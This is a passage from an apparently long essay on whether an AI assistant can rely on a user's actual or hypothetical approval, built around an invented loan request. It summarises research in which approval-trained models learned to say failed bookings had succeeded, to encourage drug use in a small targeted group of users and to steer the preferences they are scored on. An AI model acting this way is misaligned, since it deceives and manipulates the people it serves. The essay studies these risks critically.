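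The loan must also call for an explanation. At $120,000, it is far larger than a birthday present, but it is 30 percent of her savings and he is supposed to pay it back. Family affection could explain a loan with fair interest and a claim on the firm's assets if he defaults. It is a less convincing explanation for a loan with no interest and no repayment date, under which she would be repaid only after every other lender. If Ruth relies on him to manage her money and the terms are that bad, a court would probably expect him to explain them.

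Arranging the adviser would not prove undue influence, as *Rea v Rea* shows, but it could make the advice much less useful as a rebuttal. An adviser who also works for the business, or who knows only what the nephew has told him, is unlikely to free Ruth to make up her own mind. Better evidence of a free decision would include:

- a private meeting with an adviser whom Ruth chose and who knows her total savings, her likely care costs and the firm's debts
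- a discussion of alternatives, such as a smaller loan or a gift in her will
- reasons in her own words, and signs that she can turn down her nephew's suggestions, as Anna turned down Rita's
- a wish to support the business that she expressed before he began visiting every day
- a few days to think after the advice, without him asking for an answer

Ruth's assistant does not have to investigate her family before taking precautions. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a couple took out a joint mortgage of £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it would pay the man's own debts. The judges held that when more than a trivial part of a joint loan will pay one partner's debts, the bank must follow the protective steps from Etridge, which include making sure that the risks are explained to the other partner. The bank had not done so, and Catherine Waller-Edwards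 won her appeal. The judges chose a simple rule because lenders can apply it without judging how risky a particular relationship is.

The assistant could use a similar rule for every large transfer to a friend or relative. It would talk to Ruth alone, explain the risks, suggest an independent adviser and wait a few days. Because it would do the same for a loan to her sister, Ruth would have less reason to feel that it was accusing her nephew. If she still said yes, it should normally send the money, even if it thought the loan unwise. It should also apply these precautions to its own recommendations, because Ruth trusts it with her savings too.

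## When the AI shapes the endorsement it learns from

Ruth's assistant decides what to show her, when to ask about the loan and how to word the question, so it can influence the approval it learns from. If its training rewards approval, it can raise its score by doing what Ruth wants or by changing what she wants. Changing what she wants is sometimes easier, and the assistant can learn to do it without any plan to deceive her, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to approval before.

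### A learner that can predict the answers

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers a system that learns its values by asking people questions. Once it can predict their answers, its current values can influence what it asks. It could question the people most likely to give a convenient answer, wait until someone is tired, or use a leading question. People also react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, so the system could ask about whichever case leads to the general rule that fits its current values.

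Tiredness can distort a rater's answers even if nobody exploits it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in a rater's state as a bias distinct from flattery, which depends on whether the AI's response agrees with the rater.

In Armstrong's example, a machine assigns equal probability to baking cakes and killing people as the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which is right before acting.

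- If it doesn't ask, killing three people is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its present values and baking a cake is worth 0.5, so it kills three people.
- If it asks and cannot predict the answer, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so asking is better.
- If it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1. It therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people.

The AI already knows what people would tell it, but this doesn't affect its values until someone says it. If it could bake three cakes but kill only one person, it would try very hard to get an answer.

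Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics":

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Here C(u) means that the values u are the right ones, h is any fact, and a is any action the system might take. Under this rule, no action can change, on average, the probability the system will assign to u being right. A system that expects to hear "cake" must therefore value cake already. It can still learn from answers it cannot predict, because these might shift its estimate in either direction.

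Armstrong did not know how to build such a system, so he also described one that is indifferent to changes in its values. It receives compensation for each change, so it gains nothing by preventing or encouraging one. But an indifferent assistant would have no special reason to ask Ruth what she values, and it would give up any amount of what it will value tomorrow for a tiny gain today.

### When the person's judgments change

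Armstrong's rule limits how a system steers its own values, but the system may also change the people it learns from. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this directly. At each step:

1. The world is in a state s, and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects their judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
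2. The system takes an action a.
3. The world moves to a new state s′ and the person to a new cognitive state θ′, with probabilities that depend on s, θ and a.
4. A person in state θ would give the step a score of R_θ(s, a, s′). The same person in another cognitive state might score it differently.

Most alignment methods assume that a person has a single reward function. If that function can change, someone has to decide which version of the person scores the system's behavior. In this model, a system influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence the person if all of its highest-scoring policies would do so.

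Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them now and would score the first one −100, but seeing it would make him a conspiracy theorist, and he would then score each later one 100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, converting him gives a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three, so the best policy for any plan longer than two steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time implicitly add up scores in this way.

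The numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the influence is bad, because they could be the same for piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves.

### Four standards for Ruth's spare money

Suppose Ruth has $200 left over each month, and her assistant sets up one standing order for two months. It can leave the money in savings, as would happen without it, or put it towards day trips. It can also put the money into a share-trading app and send her excited updates that get her hooked by the second month. Ruth is cautious now, but if nobody influenced her, she would be keener on trips next month because her hip is healing. In this invented example, the versions of Ruth would score one month of each option as follows:

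| Option | Ruth now | Ruth next month, left alone | Ruth next month, hooked on trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Day trips | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Trading | −3 | −5 | 10 |

Only the trading order gets her hooked. The two-month totals depend on whose scores count:

| Standard | Who scores each month | Savings | Day trips | Trading | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Ruth as she is now, for both months | 8 | 4 | −6 | Savings |
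| Current | Ruth as she is in that month | 5 | 8 | 7 | Day trips |
| Final | Ruth as she ends up, for both months | 2 | 12 | 20 | Trading |
| Natural | Ruth as she would have been without the assistant | 5 | 8 | −8 | Day trips |

Under the initial standard, the assistant gets no credit for getting Ruth hooked, but her wish to go out after she recovers doesn't count either. The standard can even lead a system to change someone for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that acts on this ambition would push him into a life he comes to hate, and would keep encouraging him because he once wanted to be a poet.

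The current standard seems safe over two months, but over three months day trips total 14 and trading totals 17, so the assistant would get Ruth hooked on trading. Shorter plans don't reliably prevent this kind of harm, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but makes people trust the site less later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

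The final standard is the most dangerous because the assistant can change the preferences of the person who will judge it. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this standard, because people judge an answer after it may have influenced them. Feedback after the outcome helped in the shopping experiment, but it would help much less if the chatbot had also changed what buyers wanted from a television.

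The natural standard avoids rewarding the assistant for Ruth's new love of trading. But it also doesn't reward the assistant for improving her judgment, for example by teaching her to read accounts. And because Ruth's nephew visits every day, the preferences she would develop without the assistant may still reflect his pressure.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter alternative. The system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. In the example, Ruth now prefers savings to both other options, so the assistant must leave the money where it is. This protects her from the trading app, but an assistant that followed the rule everywhere might rarely act.

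Hypothetical endorsement is another possible standard. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal that judges everything from one "correct" cognitive state. If Ruth's developer specifies C before the assistant acts, the assistant no longer gains directly by changing the actual Ruth. But the developer still has to justify choosing C, and serving Ruth_C can change Ruth for the worse, just as serving Derek's ambition changed him.

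### What models have learned from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on user approval leads it to shape that approval. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a trip. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling.

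In another setting, users described temptations such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of these users likely to reward encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice, so an average over all users would hardly show the harmful behavior.

Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model talked more users out of booking. Scores on common tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little. Williams and colleagues used no real people, and the models they tested are now old. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in products.

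*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a real product. Its developers found that models that predicted users' thumbs up largely agreed with their main reward model but were unsuitable to train on directly. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. They also tended to rate the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. The developers now use these predictions only as an extra score for ranking possible answers. For Ruth's assistant, the bias against questions could be as harmful as flattery, because "What would happen if he couldn't repay you?" may be the most useful thing it can say.

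Better reward models probably won't solve the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealized case with unlimited data and still finds flattery, because people's preferences already favor it. A developer can penalize agreement, but Ruth is sometimes right, and the assistant should then agree with her. It is unclear how much of the benefit of preference learning would remain under such a penalty.

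### How far AI can move people

The evidence that AI can change real people's minds is much stronger than it was in 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. After coaching with the same AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

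The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. In a new donation decision about four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect. AI's effect in the policy discussions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

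AI can also move people towards false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in it. Participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it, so people's trust in an assistant is poor evidence that it has informed them well. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead.

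All these people had agreed to a conversation in which something tried to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert influence in everyday use. Its 3,160 participants first had four weeks to get used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

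| Measure | Eight weeks of covert influence | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the opinion scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was weak partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to mention basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 percent of the covert group never encountered a mention of it. But even on people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

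*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), published a week before this experiment, argued that the large effects found in studies had not appeared in the real world. This is less reassuring about Ruth than about elections, because she often talks to her assistant about money and may ask it directly about the loan. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison. The assistant also knows a great deal about her, though *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies disagree about how much personal tailoring adds. Ruth may still be harder to persuade, since many people have weak opinions about basic income and she probably has stronger feelings about her nephew.

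### The same problem in a simulation

The same problem can arise when an assistant only predicts what Ruth_C would endorse and has no need to persuade Ruth. Someone or something has to choose the facts and arguments that Ruth_C encounters, and that choice can steer her just as a persuader would steer Ruth.

Suppose C is an hour's reading about the loan, and 20 different reading lists all look fair. Ruth_C would usually refuse, but each list has an independent 10 percent chance of leading her to say yes. The chance that at least one does so is

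1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An assistant that tries all 20 and reports only a yes can accurately claim that a well-informed Ruth endorsed the loan. If training rewards completed transfers, it will favour any way of predicting Ruth's answer that tends to end in approval, even if the assistant never deliberately searches for a yes.

A simulated Ruth is also easier to steer in some ways. Velez's participants could notice bias and say they wanted to stop using the chatbot. Ruth_C cannot close the app or ask her sister's opinion, and perhaps nobody will ever see the argument that convinced her.

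A partial remedy, suggested by Armstrong's rule, is to ensure that whoever chooses the reading can't benefit from a predictable shift in the answer. A developer could have someone with no stake in the loan choose the lists before the assistant makes any prediction, and require the assistant to report every result. If Ruth heard that she would probably refuse after 18 of the lists and accept after two, she would get a very different impression than if she heard about only one of those two. The person who chooses the lists would still have some power over the result, but that power would be easier to check.

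### Telling persuasion from manipulation

The assistant cannot avoid influencing Ruth, since even an accurate answer about the debts may change her mind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws the common distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them.

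Lying about the debts is clearly manipulative. But some philosophers argue that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons, and the assistant could do this too. It might know that Ruth dreads care homes and mention only the true facts that bring one to mind. She could check every fact and still not realize that the assistant had chosen them to make her refuse.

Carlsmith considers whether a method of persuasion would have worked for any claim. If a pattern of pixels could convince Ruth of anything, her new belief deserves little trust. Costello's experiment gives some reason for suspicion on this test, because AI could move people both towards and away from the same conspiracy theory. Instructing the AI to be accurate made its persuasion depend more on whether the claim had good evidence.

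The test is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Ruth would probably have loved a different nephew if she had grown close to him instead, but this doesn't make her love a product of manipulation. Some messages might damage people's judgment because of what they say, and the test would miss them because changing their content would make them harmless.

Another test is whether the AI would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Anthropic's constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be. The hidden instruction in Velez's experiment fails this test. But openness does not make influence weak or harmless. Participants could easily tell that the single conversation was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them about ten times as far. So it isn't enough for the assistant to tell Ruth "I'm trying to change your mind." It would have to tell her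 something like "I chose these five facts because they were the most likely to make you refuse."

A more informative question is whether Ruth would accept the influence if she knew how it worked. She might welcome a reminder of her care costs but object to the assistant raising them whenever she felt lonely. It is hard to decide when to ask her, because the influence itself may change her answer. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is happy with her diet. Alice now approves of the influence, but she would have been horrified beforehand.

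As with brainwashing, approval beforehand is better evidence than approval afterward, though someone with a prejudice might refuse any conversation that could weaken it. The test itself also relies on a hypothetical endorsement, which the assistant might predict badly. The assistant can often avoid having to guess by describing the method to Ruth and asking whether she minds.

I would treat each of the three tests as grounds for suspicion, not as a definition. They are most useful when they agree. If a method works equally well for true and false claims, depends on secrecy, and would anger Ruth if she understood it, any approval it produces should be heavily discounted.

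### Governing how preferences change

If influence is unavoidable, developers could try to govern it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes treating alignment as a control problem over how people's preferences develop. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values, all of which can change through interaction with an AI system. Even asking someone what they prefer can help form the preference.

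Under this proposal, a good course of change is coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering for the person. Ruth may simultaneously want to end an awkward conversation, help her nephew, be a generous aunt and stay independent. An assistant that learned only from her quick yes could strengthen her wish to end the conversation at the expense of the others. Tracking each wish separately would at least show whether this was happening.

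The proposal addresses a real gap, but the word "control" is somewhat worrying because a system that controls Ruth's preferences needs a target for how they should develop. Coherence may be a poor target if she has good reasons to be torn. Carroll and colleagues' comparison of standards also suggests that no simple rule will supply the right one. Limits on methods, such as a ban on lies and hidden pressure, are therefore easier to defend than a plan for what Ruth should come to want.

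For the loan, the assistant should ask Ruth what she thinks before it gives an opinion, and record her answer. It should agree with her in advance on when to ask again, so that it can't wait for an evening when she is tired. It should present both sides at similar length and tell her how it chose the facts, since 37 claims in one conversation could overwhelm her even if all were true. The assistant's developer should not reward it for getting either a yes or a no.

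Waiting a few days protects Ruth from deciding in haste, but it probably protects her less from persuasion. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot gave people a more favourable view of social media, and about 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. Hearing the other side may help more, since later corrections in Costello's experiments reversed the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory. If the assistant has argued strongly for or against the loan, Ruth should talk to an adviser who has seen what it told her, and the developer should give more weight to what she says after that conversation.

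## When different routes of reflection end in different places

Even if someone with no stake in the loan chooses what Ruth learns about it, she has to learn it in some order. She might read the accounts before she hears her nephew's plans, or hear the plans first and then read the accounts hoping the plans will work. Reflection is path-dependent if learning the same facts and arguments in a different order would change a person's values or decision. If Ruth's reflection is path-dependent, "what Ruth would endorse if she thought it through" has more than one answer, even though every version of her knows the same things and nobody has tried to steer her.

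The order in which people learn facts can affect where their reflection leads, because an early fact affects how closely they examine later ones, and because some of what they do along the way changes what they care about. By contrast, an ideal reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. In Carlsmith's example, you meet someone who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical job, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. You could have met other people first and acquired other values, without making a mistake on either route.

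### One person with several ideal selves

Many philosophers assume that full information and faultless reasoning would turn each person into a single ideal self. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that there would be many, and that they would disagree. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, close relationships and interesting work, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

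1. Greenie's desires do not settle how much of one she should give up for another, such as her health for the environment.
2. She could therefore make them coherent in several ways. One ideal self is a marine biologist, another is a banker who finances green technology, and another is an eco-terrorist who enjoys planning attacks on power stations and has good friends among the other attackers.
3. If a single ideal self could understand all these lives, she might find several of them equally attractive and have no advice about which to choose.
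4. If no single self could understand them all, Greenie has several advisers who cannot agree. The terrorist despises the comfortable life of a conservationist, who is horrified by the terrorist's violence.
5. Either way, idealizing Greenie does not tell her what to do.

A natural way to break the tie is to pick the ideal self most like the actual Greenie. Horne doubts that this would leave only one ideal self, because closeness could depend on how many of her desires survive, how strong they are or how long she has had them. Horne also points out that people idealize because actual selves make mistakes, so resembling the actual self is not obviously a merit. This second objection is good if the ideal self is supposed to define what is good for Greenie, but much weaker if someone wants to act on her behalf without asking, because closeness to the actual person then helps explain why the endorsement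 should count for her.

### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they cannot assess beforehand. Someone who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for them, and becoming a parent may also change what they want most. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have become vampires and say they would never go back, but they now have a vampire's tastes.

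Before such an experience, people don't know what they are judging, and afterwards the experience has changed how they judge it. Sobel's adviser faced a similar difficulty in comparing whole lives from the inside, but Paul's problem can arise in a single choice. Surveys of parents can help predict whether you would be glad to have had a child, but they can't settle whether that later gladness should count for you now. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

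Reading accounts is unlikely to transform Ruth, but six months of helping at her nephew's business might. She could come to love the place and care more about its staff than about staying in her own home. Her assistant should not count the endorsement of a Ruth changed in this way alongside the endorsements of versions of her who have only read and talked, unless the actual Ruth wants to spend the six months there knowing that they might change her.

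### Order effects in moral judgment

Experiments show that the order in which people consider cases can affect their judgments even when nothing transformative happens. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them by switching it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, or by pushing someone into its path. Of the philosophers, 54 percent rated the two acts the same if they read about the switch first, compared with 73 percent if they read about the push first. Other academics shifted about as much, from 55 to 71 percent. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly to match, but people who have just accepted the switch usually still condemn the push.

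In a larger experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect (*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants read about dropping a person into the trolley's path with a lever instead of pushing them. The table combines philosophers and non-philosophers.

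| Measure | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the switch, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated push and switch the same | 24 percent | 45 percent |
| Rated drop and switch the same | 46 percent | 70 percent |

The average rating of the switch therefore moved from slightly good to slightly bad, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Ratings of the push moved by only 0.18. Philosophers, including those who said they were experts on these cases or already had a stable opinion about them, were about as sensitive to order as everyone else.

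The researchers also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but the researchers found no sign that the order of the cases affected them less.

The two studies are good evidence that order affects judgments about particular cases, but weak evidence that it changes people's principles, which would be closer to a change in values. After presenting the cases, the researchers asked participants about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read about the switch first, and 46 percent if they had read about the push first. In the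 later study, the figures were 59 and 62 percent, so the effect did not reappear.

### What remains of a weekend's deliberation

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) gave people a weekend to reflect rather than a minute or two. They brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas in September 2019, and all but three completed the weekend. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. They gave their opinions in confidential questionnaires before and after, and a control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

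Some views changed a lot. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and support for protecting people who had entered the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. The control group's views hardly changed.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that ten months later, participants' views on the 26 most polarized proposals had moved much of the way back, and the remaining change seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. Yet a year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The researchers think the weekend had made participants more engaged in politics. If so, asking people the same policy questions again can miss a lasting effect on how they act.

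Views lasted better after a later event on voting and elections, which more than 500 people attended online. Helena's *America in One Room*, a follow-up report by the organization behind the project, gives these levels of support:

| Statement or proposal | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50 percent | 65 percent | 58 percent |
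| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 percent | 53 percent | 49 percent |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57 percent | 64 percent | 64 percent |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65 percent | 75 percent | 74 percent |

The difference may be due to the topics or just to the shorter wait.

When participants' views drift back, someone has to decide whether their considered judgment is the one they held on the Sunday they left or the one they held the following summer. Fishkin and colleagues prefer Sunday's, because participants had just heard the competing arguments and had not yet returned to their usual friends and news. That is reasonable for a one-time public consultation, but less reassuring for Ruth, who may be waiting for repayments long after she has forgotten the arguments that persuaded her.

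The weekend also provides only indirect evidence about path dependence, because it did not compare different routes of reflection. Participants formed about 40 small groups, each of which had a different conversation about the same material. Measuring how far apart the groups' views ended up would come closer to a test.

Neither the trolley studies nor the deliberation weekends can show what would happen over years of reflection. People with more time might notice that the order in which they considered things had influenced them and correct for it, so that different routes led them to the same views. But early differences could also grow, because they lead people to different books, friends and jobs. Confidence in either outcome would go well beyond this evidence.

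### Six orders for Ruth's loan

Suppose Ruth will read the accounts, have a long talk with her nephew about his plans, and spend a day at the care home she might need if her savings ran out. She can do these three things in six different orders. Suppose also that she refuses the $120,000 loan whenever she visits the care home first, because she then sees everything else as a threat to her own home. The last column describes a $30,000 loan that she can call in at a month's notice.

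| Order | Endorses lending $120,000 | Would rather lend $30,000 than nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, nephew, care home | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts, care home, nephew | Yes | Yes |
| Nephew, accounts, care home | Yes | Yes |
| Nephew, care home, accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Care home, accounts, nephew | No | Yes |
| Care home, nephew, accounts | No | Yes |

If an endorsement counts only when every admissible route leads to it, Ruth does not endorse the large loan. But she does not reject it on every route either, so the outcome depends on the default when routes disagree, which here is that the money stays in her account. Requiring unanimity gives great power to whoever decides which routes are admissible, since someone who opposes the loan can block it by finding one admissible route that ends in refusal. Unanimity is more useful for ruling options out. For example, probably no version of Ruth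 would lend all $400,000.

Under a majority rule, the large loan passes by four to two. Four out of six is exactly two-thirds, so the loan also passes under a rule that requires at least two-thirds, but fails under one that requires more than two-thirds.

These shares also depend on how someone divides the inputs, even if Ruth learns the same things overall. Suppose the accounts become two separate documents, and Ruth still refuses only when the care home comes first. She now endorses the loan after three-quarters of the possible orders, which is enough for either two-thirds rule. If the day at the care home instead becomes two half-day visits, and she refuses whenever one of them comes first, she endorses the loan after only half of the orders. Weighting every order equally is another choice, and ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million orders to consider.

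The smaller loan makes much of this disagreement less important. Every version of Ruth prefers it to lending nothing, so it passes under all of these rules. A majority would still choose the large loan over the small one, but Ruth can lend more later if she starts with $30,000, and she may not be able to get $120,000 back once she has lent it. She would also find out whether her nephew makes his payments, which she couldn't learn from any of the three inputs.

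However, the right to call the loan back is little use if he has already spent the money and cannot borrow elsewhere. The small loan could also change Ruth, who may find it harder to refuse the next request once she has a stake in the business. The assistant should therefore ask her, before she makes the small loan, what would have to happen for her to lend more.

### Small steps that each stage approves

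A person could also avoid choosing a whole route in advance. In a comment on Carlsmith's argument, Christiano agreed that an idealized self's judgment doesn't really work as a definition of what is good, but thought it was a useful guide. Because many self-ratifying procedures are bad, he suggested taking very small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next. The chain of delegates applies the same idea to an AI's decisions.

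Small steps protect people from sudden changes that they would reject if they understood them. Ruth can judge much more reliably whether another evening with the accounts would help her than whether ten years of philosophy would. But small steps do not remove path dependence. Ruth may be equally happy to start with the accounts or the care home, and approve of each later step, yet reach a different decision depending on where she started.

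Christiano thinks the method quickly loses its value once people have dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems, such as the risk of extinction or destructive conflict. They then have to decide which kinds of reflection are best. Even the early steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and each way of reflecting can strengthen some at the expense of others. Ruth, for example, may become more cautious after an evening with the accounts and more generous after an evening with her nephew.

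### Legitimate deliberation

Another approach is to judge the quality of each route instead of counting where the routes end. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposes that AI systems should aim at legitimate reasoning. Demski first defines endorsement as a kind of trust. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim x if, on learning that he gives it probability q, she would expect to give it the same probability:

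P_Alice(x | P_Bob(x) = q) = q

Some philosophers hold that a rational person should trust their own future opinions in this way. Demski thinks this is unrealistic for people, who forget things and are sometimes drunk or exhausted. It would also be dangerous in an AI, which might manipulate its trainers into approving of what it had done and then treat their approval as correct. An AI also shouldn't search for whatever people are most likely to endorse, because it would probably find a weakness in their judgment.

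Demski calls reasoning legitimate if people ought to endorse it. Demski lists dozens of possible signs of legitimacy, such as valid logic, credible assumptions and a real attempt to disprove the conclusion, and expects that no simple theory will capture them all. A conclusion gains support if several independent lines of reasoning reach it, and also if no equally legitimate argument supports the opposite.

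By these standards, the four routes on which Ruth endorses the large loan are weaker support than they seem. They use the same three inputs, so they are not independent, and the two routes on which she refuses look just as legitimate. If her sister and an accountant separately endorsed the loan based on different evidence, that would add much more support than reordering the same inputs.

In a comment under the essay, a reader objects that people also have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to different end points. The reader recommends making changes that seem legitimate by present standards, while accepting that slightly different standards would have led somewhere else. This seems right, because standards of legitimacy can rule out a route on which the nephew hides his debts, but they give no obvious reason to start with the accounts rather than the care home.

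### Leaving the choice to the actual person

Horne considers letting a person's ideal selves vote. One method is the Borda count, in which each self ranks the options. With three options, a self's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its last gets none. Suppose the four versions of Ruth who endorse the large loan rank the small loan second and lending nothing last, while the two who refuse the large loan rank the small loan first, lending nothing second and the large loan last. The two loans then tie with eight points each, and lending nothing gets two.

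Horne expects that a better voting method could deal with ties. His deeper objection is that no real person could work out how all their ideal selves would vote. Even if they could, the result might not move them, because the selves on the winning side might have incompatible reasons.

Horne's own solution is to let the actual person choose among her possible ideal selves. Greenie should do what she would be advised to do by the ideal self she would choose to become if she knew about them all. Horne defends giving her this choice, even though her ignorance and confusion were the reason for idealizing, because the candidates are all informed and coherent, so any of them would be a reasonable choice. People do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

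This answer respects Greenie's authority over her own life, but as a theory it relies on another hypothetical choice. Nobody can meet all their ideal selves, and the order in which Greenie met hers might affect which one she chose. Horne accepts that the solution works only if Greenie would respond in a definite way, and the experiments on order give some reason to doubt that she would. Horne also allows that Greenie might choose the eco-terrorist. Whatever this implies about Greenie's own reasons, it would not permit her to harm the people who work at the power station.

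The idea is much more convincing when a real person faces a few routes she can understand. Ruth's assistant can tell her that she would probably make the large loan after four of the six orders, and that both orders ending in a refusal begin with the care home. It does not have to decide whether four out of six is enough. Ruth might realize that she had been avoiding the question of where she will live, or decide that the visit would only frighten her. Either would be more useful to her than the count alone. Because the assistant has to mention one result first, it should show her all six together and ask her again a few days later.

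## Estimating the hypothetical answer from real evidence

In the count of Ruth's six routes, the assistant already knew how each would end. In practice it would have to predict the endings, and a condition can be admissible even if nobody can tell what the person would endorse under it. The best evidence on such predictions comes from hospitals, where relatives often have to make them. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70 percent of deaths in American intensive care units result from decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment, but only about 5 percent of patients can make these decisions themselves.

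### How well relatives predict

Nobody can check a substituted judgment with an unconscious patient, so researchers study people who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness, ask the patient which treatments he would want, and separately ask his wife or another likely decision-maker to predict his answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a typical scenario, in which a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks he is unlikely to wake up. The patient is asked whether anyone should try to revive him if his heart stops.

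The same three researchers had pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patient had picked did no better than the next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Doctors did worse than surrogates in several studies.

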